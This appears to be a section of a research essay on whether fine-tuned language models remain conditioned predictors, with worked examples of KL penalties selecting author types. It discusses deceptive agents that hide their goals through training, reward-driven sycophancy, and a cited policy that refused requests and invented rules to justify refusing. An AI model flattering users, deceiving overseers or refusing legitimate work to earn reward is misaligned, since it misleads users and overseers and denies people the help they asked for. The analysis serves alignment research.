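The decline of the penalty also matters for the conditioning hypothesis, the claim that a fine-tuned model is still a predictor of text, conditioned on some event such as people approving of the answer, and has not become an agent with goals. The strict form of the hypothesis requires the model's probabilities to match such a conditional distribution, and measurements of mode collapse show that they often don't. In a looser form, the claim is that fine-tuning selects among the kinds of author in the training text. This fits some recent findings but is hard to reconcile with others. Even if the hypothesis is true, the model may be unsafe, because the reward can select bad authors.

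### The hypothesis

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask how people could safely use a very capable pretrained model. They describe it as a predictor whose view of the world comes through a "camera", their word for the procedure that collected the training data. To predict text well, the model has to represent the people and events behind the text and how the text reached the dataset. A prompt then acts as evidence from which the model infers what sort of world would contain that text, and it continues the text accordingly.

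When given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. When the same title was labelled as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction to a report that claimed to present a full solution. The label changed which document the model was predicting, but it gave no assurance that the solution would work, because a prompt can only condition on what a document looks like. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, which complicates the example.

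Hubinger and colleagues think a pure predictor would be safer than an agent because the predictor outputs its best guess about what would come next in the data, regardless of that output's effects. It would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would do so.

They also expect it to be easier to get a predictor from pretraining than to train a system with some other safe goal. They most want to avoid a deceptive agent, which has some other goal and predicts well only to get through training. Training is more likely to produce one if the intended goal is much harder to describe than the simplest long-term goals. "Satisfy human preferences" takes many bits to specify, even for a system that understands the world perfectly, while "predict the next token" takes few. They concede that a predictor also needs some notion of which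 data source it is predicting, and that this extra complexity could make deception more likely again.

A predictor can still be dangerous if it predicts something dangerous. If the prompt suggests that an AI wrote the text, the model will predict what an AI would write, and that AI may be unsafe. Hubinger and colleagues therefore propose conditioning the model on people who do difficult work in a world without such AIs.

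In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues apply this picture to fine-tuning. A prompt can only supply a particular text, whereas a reward can express a condition such as "some text that meets these criteria". They introduce the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", that RLHF produces a predictor implementing some conditional of the pretrained distribution. They do not claim to know that it is true, but add that if it is always true, anyone who hopes to use RLHF to build something other than a predictor will get a system with different safety properties than they planned for.

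### What the penalty is supposed to do

Korbak and colleagues show that the KL-regularised optimum is a Bayesian posterior, which gives a reason why reinforcement learning should leave a predictor behind, as the hypothesis requires. Hubinger and colleagues write that if this result holds in practice, training with a KL penalty would be an effective way of making the hypothesis true. Without a penalty, the reward counts as absolute truth and the update is infinite. Hubinger and colleagues also want the penalty because many rewards make sense only up to a point. A developer who asks for "a world with more of property X" doesn't usually want as much of X as possible.

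But Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the KL penalty has to be explicit. They cite Gao and colleagues' finding that an explicit penalty worked much like early stopping and brought no extra true reward. That finding is about how much reward a model earns, rather than how it behaves in new situations, which is the subject of the hypothesis. The penalised models did earn more proxy reward than unpenalised ones at the same divergence, so they must have learned different policies. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess is that some kind of KL regularisation is important, but that the exact kind is less so. They accept that the mathematical result does not cover early stopping or PPO's limits on each update.

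Hubinger and colleagues' main evidence of a gap between theory and practice is mode collapse. A conditioned model would keep the reference model's relative probabilities for equally rewarded answers, but real models often lose them, as d'Aliberti and colleagues later measured with ModeBench. Hubinger and colleagues take this as a hint that fine-tuned models may differ from conditioned predictors in other, more worrying ways. They also think mode collapse could help, because pretrained models spread their probability widely enough to produce some text that no person would write, and a narrower model may do so less often.

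### Should a model always give its best answer?

When Korbak summarised the Bayesian argument in an online post, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, disagreed in the comments about the purpose of the KL penalty. He argued that a model should often converge on the single answer that looks best given its beliefs. If someone wants ten different attempts at a problem, he wrote, the reward should encourage variety, for example by scoring a solution on the assumption that the earlier attempts failed. Christiano regarded staying close to web text as something of a hack. He valued the penalty because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

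Evan Hubinger disagreed. Christiano's plan depends on people eventually giving good feedback, even on goals such as telling the truth about complex matters, and Hubinger did not expect that to succeed. If feedback stays flawed, keeping the model close to existing data protects against it exploiting the flaws. And if developers want a good predictor of the world, a penalty that turns training on feedback into a way of conditioning that predictor is what they need.

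Korbak gave a third reason in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a collection of his forum posts and comments. Web text may already roughly match human preferences and need only a small correction. If so, the reward model has to be accurate only on text that resembles web text, which is easier than being accurate on all text. He added that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly.

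The dispute depends mostly on how good feedback can become. If the reward is perfect, Christiano's position is hard to argue against for any task where one answer is enough. If the reward is flawed, the overoptimisation experiments support some limit on optimisation, but they support Christiano's reason for that limit as much as Hubinger's. They do not show that a model trained under such a limit is still a predictor.

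Another commenter objected that the argument fits only models that write a single text. A model that queries a search engine or talks to a person, as future systems probably will, is choosing actions, and there we want the best policy. Korbak answered that such a policy is a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and that each can collapse onto a single best action, which is arguably what one wants from reinforcement learning. He saw the question of whether to stay close to the original distribution as philosophical. Closeness has at most instrumental value if language training is only a means of building a decision-maker, but it may be valuable in itself if the aim is an oracle, a system that answers questions from human knowledge.

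Developers now train many models to use tools over dozens of turns, and the argument in Korbak's own reply no longer supports describing those models as conditioned predictors.

### When the reward selects the wrong authors

Suppose now that the hypothesis is exactly true, and that the reference is a mixture of author types. Type k has weight wₖ and writes answers with distribution πₖ, so π₀(y) = Σ wₖ · πₖ(y). Tilting the mixture tilts each type's own answers and also changes the weights:

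new wₖ = wₖ · Mₖ / Z, where Mₖ = E[ exp(r(y)/β) ] over answers from type k.

Suppose 99% of the authors in the reference distribution are candid and receive a reward of 1, while 1% are flatterers and receive 2 because raters like being agreed with. The flatterers' odds start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of exp(1/β).

| β | Share of answers from flatterers | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
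|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 1.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 1.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.60 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.00 | 4.6 |

Every row describes a reweighted mixture of the same human authors. At β = 0.2 the model flatters its users most of the time, but it has no goal of pleasing them. Each answer is still a sample of how some people write. Hubinger and colleagues describe this possibility using the example of a reward based on how beautiful people find an image. The model might learn to aim for beauty, or it might condition on a sycophantic person who wants the rater's approval.

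Long conversations make the selection stronger. If one author writes ten messages and the rewards add up, the reward gap between the types is 10 instead of 1, and at β = 1 flatterers write 99.6% of conversations. The KL divergence from switching entirely to flatterers is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the conversation lasts. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment exploited the same feature of a limit on total KL.

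The weights depend on the average of the exponential, which isn't the exponential of the average. Suppose an erratic type replaces the flatterers, earning 4 in a tenth of its answers and nothing in the rest. Its average reward is 0.4, well below the candid authors' 1. At β = 5, its share falls from 1% to 0.92%. At β = 0.5, its share rises to 29%, nearly all of it from the rare high-scoring answers. A weak penalty therefore favours types that sometimes score very well, even if they usually do badly.

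Authors who earn the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, a reward for helpfulness is consistent with both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". If both earn the same reward in training, the balance between them comes entirely from the pretrained model, and developers can't tell from the reward which one they have.

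One remedy they suggest is to set the reward to the logarithm of a probability that people have estimated, such as the chance that an answer is truthful. Suppose 1% of answers are flattering and the rest candid, and raters give candid answers a 90% chance of being truthful and flattering ones 99%. At β = 1, the flattering share rises only to 1.1%, because Bayes' rule multiplies the weights of candid and flattering answers by 0.90 and 0.99. But the protection depends on β. A reader of Hubinger and colleagues' post suspected that the penalties people use are far weaker than Bayesian updating requires, as if the model had seen each example 50 times. That corresponds to β = 0.02, where the flattering share reaches 54%. At the β of 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, practically every answer would be flattering.

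### Two computations with the same outputs

The formula for the optimal policy specifies probabilities but not how a network computes them. In the earlier three-answer example at β = 0.5, the optimal policy starts with the token "One" 90% of the time. A predictor could compute this figure by estimating the probability of success after each possible token and conditioning on success, while an agent could compute it by estimating the value of each position and choosing actions accordingly. The two calculations are the same, since a soft value is β times the logarithm of a probability of success. Even a perfect match between a trained model and π* would therefore not show whether the model is a predictor or an agent.

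A conditioned predictor and a system that has learned to pursue reward could behave identically on every training prompt, yet differ in new situations where training no longer determines their outputs. There, the predictor continues to write what its inferred author would write, while the reward-seeking system might look for new ways to obtain reward.

Pretraining has the same ambiguity. Hubinger and colleagues list nine things a language model could be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator of individual people, a deceptive agent and a predictor of the world. They set aside four that they think could not perform well enough at high levels of capability. The remaining five include the deceptive agent and an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, which might predict poorly now to make later text easier to predict. They prefer the simple predictor on theoretical grounds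 and hope that interpretability research, which examines a network's internal workings, can confirm the choice.

Reinforcement learning weakens some of the reasons to expect that a language model won't be deceptive. A deceptive agent needs to understand its own place in the world, and next-token prediction gives a model little reason to work this out. Hubinger and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can change this. A pretrained model also needs machinery for long-term planning to predict people who plan, so fine-tuning might use that machinery without having to build it.

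### Do fine-tuned models take on personas?

The looser form of the hypothesis is testable. If fine-tuning selects a persona (a type of author or character), then traits that go together in people should change together in the model, even when the training data shows only one of them. Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow area to many others, looks like an example.

A made-up mixture of authors shows why this could happen. Suppose 1% of authors are careless or malicious about everything, 0.01% are careless or malicious only about code, and the rest are careful. Either bad type is ten times as likely as a careful author to write each example of insecure code. After ten examples, the careful authors have almost no weight left, and the broadly bad type has 99%. More insecure code leaves the ratio between the bad types at 100 to 1, because both write it equally often,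 but good answers on other subjects lower it. If the broadly bad type is a tenth as likely as the code-only type to give each good answer, three of them leave the code-only type with 91% of the weight.

Two results from the earlier experiments fit this account. In Kaczér and colleagues' models, ordinary data corrected most of the general misbehaviour but left the narrow lesson intact, as in the example. A prior that favours broadly bad authors over narrow specialists would also explain why removing a KL penalty let narrow misbehaviour spread.

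However, these results can also be explained without reference to authors. "Give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice if the question is medical", so a network biased towards simple rules would also give bad advice on other subjects. Training on ordinary data would correct this because the simple rule would no longer fit every example. To favour the persona account, an experiment would have to show that fine-tuning produces traits that occur together in human authors but do not follow from a simpler rule.

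Other findings fit poorly with a simple persona account. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, most models did not show emergent misalignment consistently, and where it appeared, it lagged behind the narrow behaviour they were trained on. If both kinds of misbehaviour came from selecting one bad author to imitate, they should appear together. The effect of answer length in *An Emergent Mirage* also suggests that some apparent changes of character are artefacts of the data.

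In Kaczér and colleagues' penalty results for medical training data, misalignment fell far more on general questions than on medical ones. This also rules out the simplest version of the persona explanation, in which a model plays one bad character to the same degree in every conversation, because reducing that character's weight would then lower misalignment by the same proportion everywhere. Either the model had also learned something specific to medicine, or medical questions evoked the character much more strongly than other questions did. All these tests used supervised fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about personas after long reinforcement learning.

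### What remains without a penalty

The hypothesis may still hold without the KL penalty. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the reference distribution conditioned on the highest reward. Korbak argued in the forum discussion that early stopping and PPO's clipping are implicit KL penalties, so training that uses them still counts as updating a prior.

This conditional is less reassuring than the one with a penalty. In the flattery example, it contains no candid authors. Ordinary gradient steps also depart from it, since they make common successful answers more likely at the expense of rare ones. A persona that is slightly more common at the start could come to dominate another that earns the same reward, for reasons unrelated to evidence about which is better. The result depends on the optimiser and on when training stops, so developers can't use a formula for the target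 to work out which conditional they have.

Total divergence indicates how much the pretrained model still constrains the choice of author. By the calculation that gave ln 100 for the flatterers, 10 nats is enough to select a type that makes up one in 22,000 of the pretrained model's authors, and 30 nats is enough for one in ten trillion. At 30 nats, one can still call the fine-tuned model a conditioned predictor of human text, but that description rules out very little.

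The newer limits on drift that Lambert describes do not restore the connection to human text, because none of them uses a model of human authors as a reference. Training on the model's own outputs may weaken that connection further. Hubinger and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on such data differs more from pretraining and makes a model more likely to predict AIs instead of people.

The policy from Liu, Yu and colleagues, which refused requests and invented rules to justify refusing, is a hard case for the hypothesis. One could describe it as the starting model conditioned on text that this judge rates highly. But that would explain the strategy only if the starting model already produced such answers with noticeable probability. Otherwise, training built the strategy step by step from rewards, and the hypothesis adds nothing to the observation that the policy earned a high score.

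### Building the condition into training

Developers who want a conditioned predictor can train one without reinforcement learning. A decision transformer learns through supervised training to predict an output's reward and then the output itself. Users can then specify the reward they want. In the flattery example, asking for a reward of 1 returns text by candid authors, and asking for 2 returns text by flatterers. Hubinger and colleagues like this control because it lets users stop at a level of performance the model can reach, much as a quantiliser does. They warn that the method is more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning if a careless user asks for a reward far above any in the training data.

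Korbak describes a similar method that begins in pretraining. A program scores the training text for a property such as harmlessness and labels it, and the model learns to predict text given its label. When the model is used, the developer supplies the good label. In his experiments, this gave better alignment and more resistance to adversarial prompts than the other methods he tried for pretraining with feedback. Korbak adds in the forum comments that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good label, and that models given the bad label tended to write toxic text.

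The case for calling the resulting model a predictor is stronger here than after reinforcement learning, because the condition is an explicit label and the training loss is the same kind as in ordinary pretraining. But the label records only what the scoring program could detect. If the program scores flattery as highly as candour, text by flatterers also gets the good label, in proportion to how often it appears in the training data.
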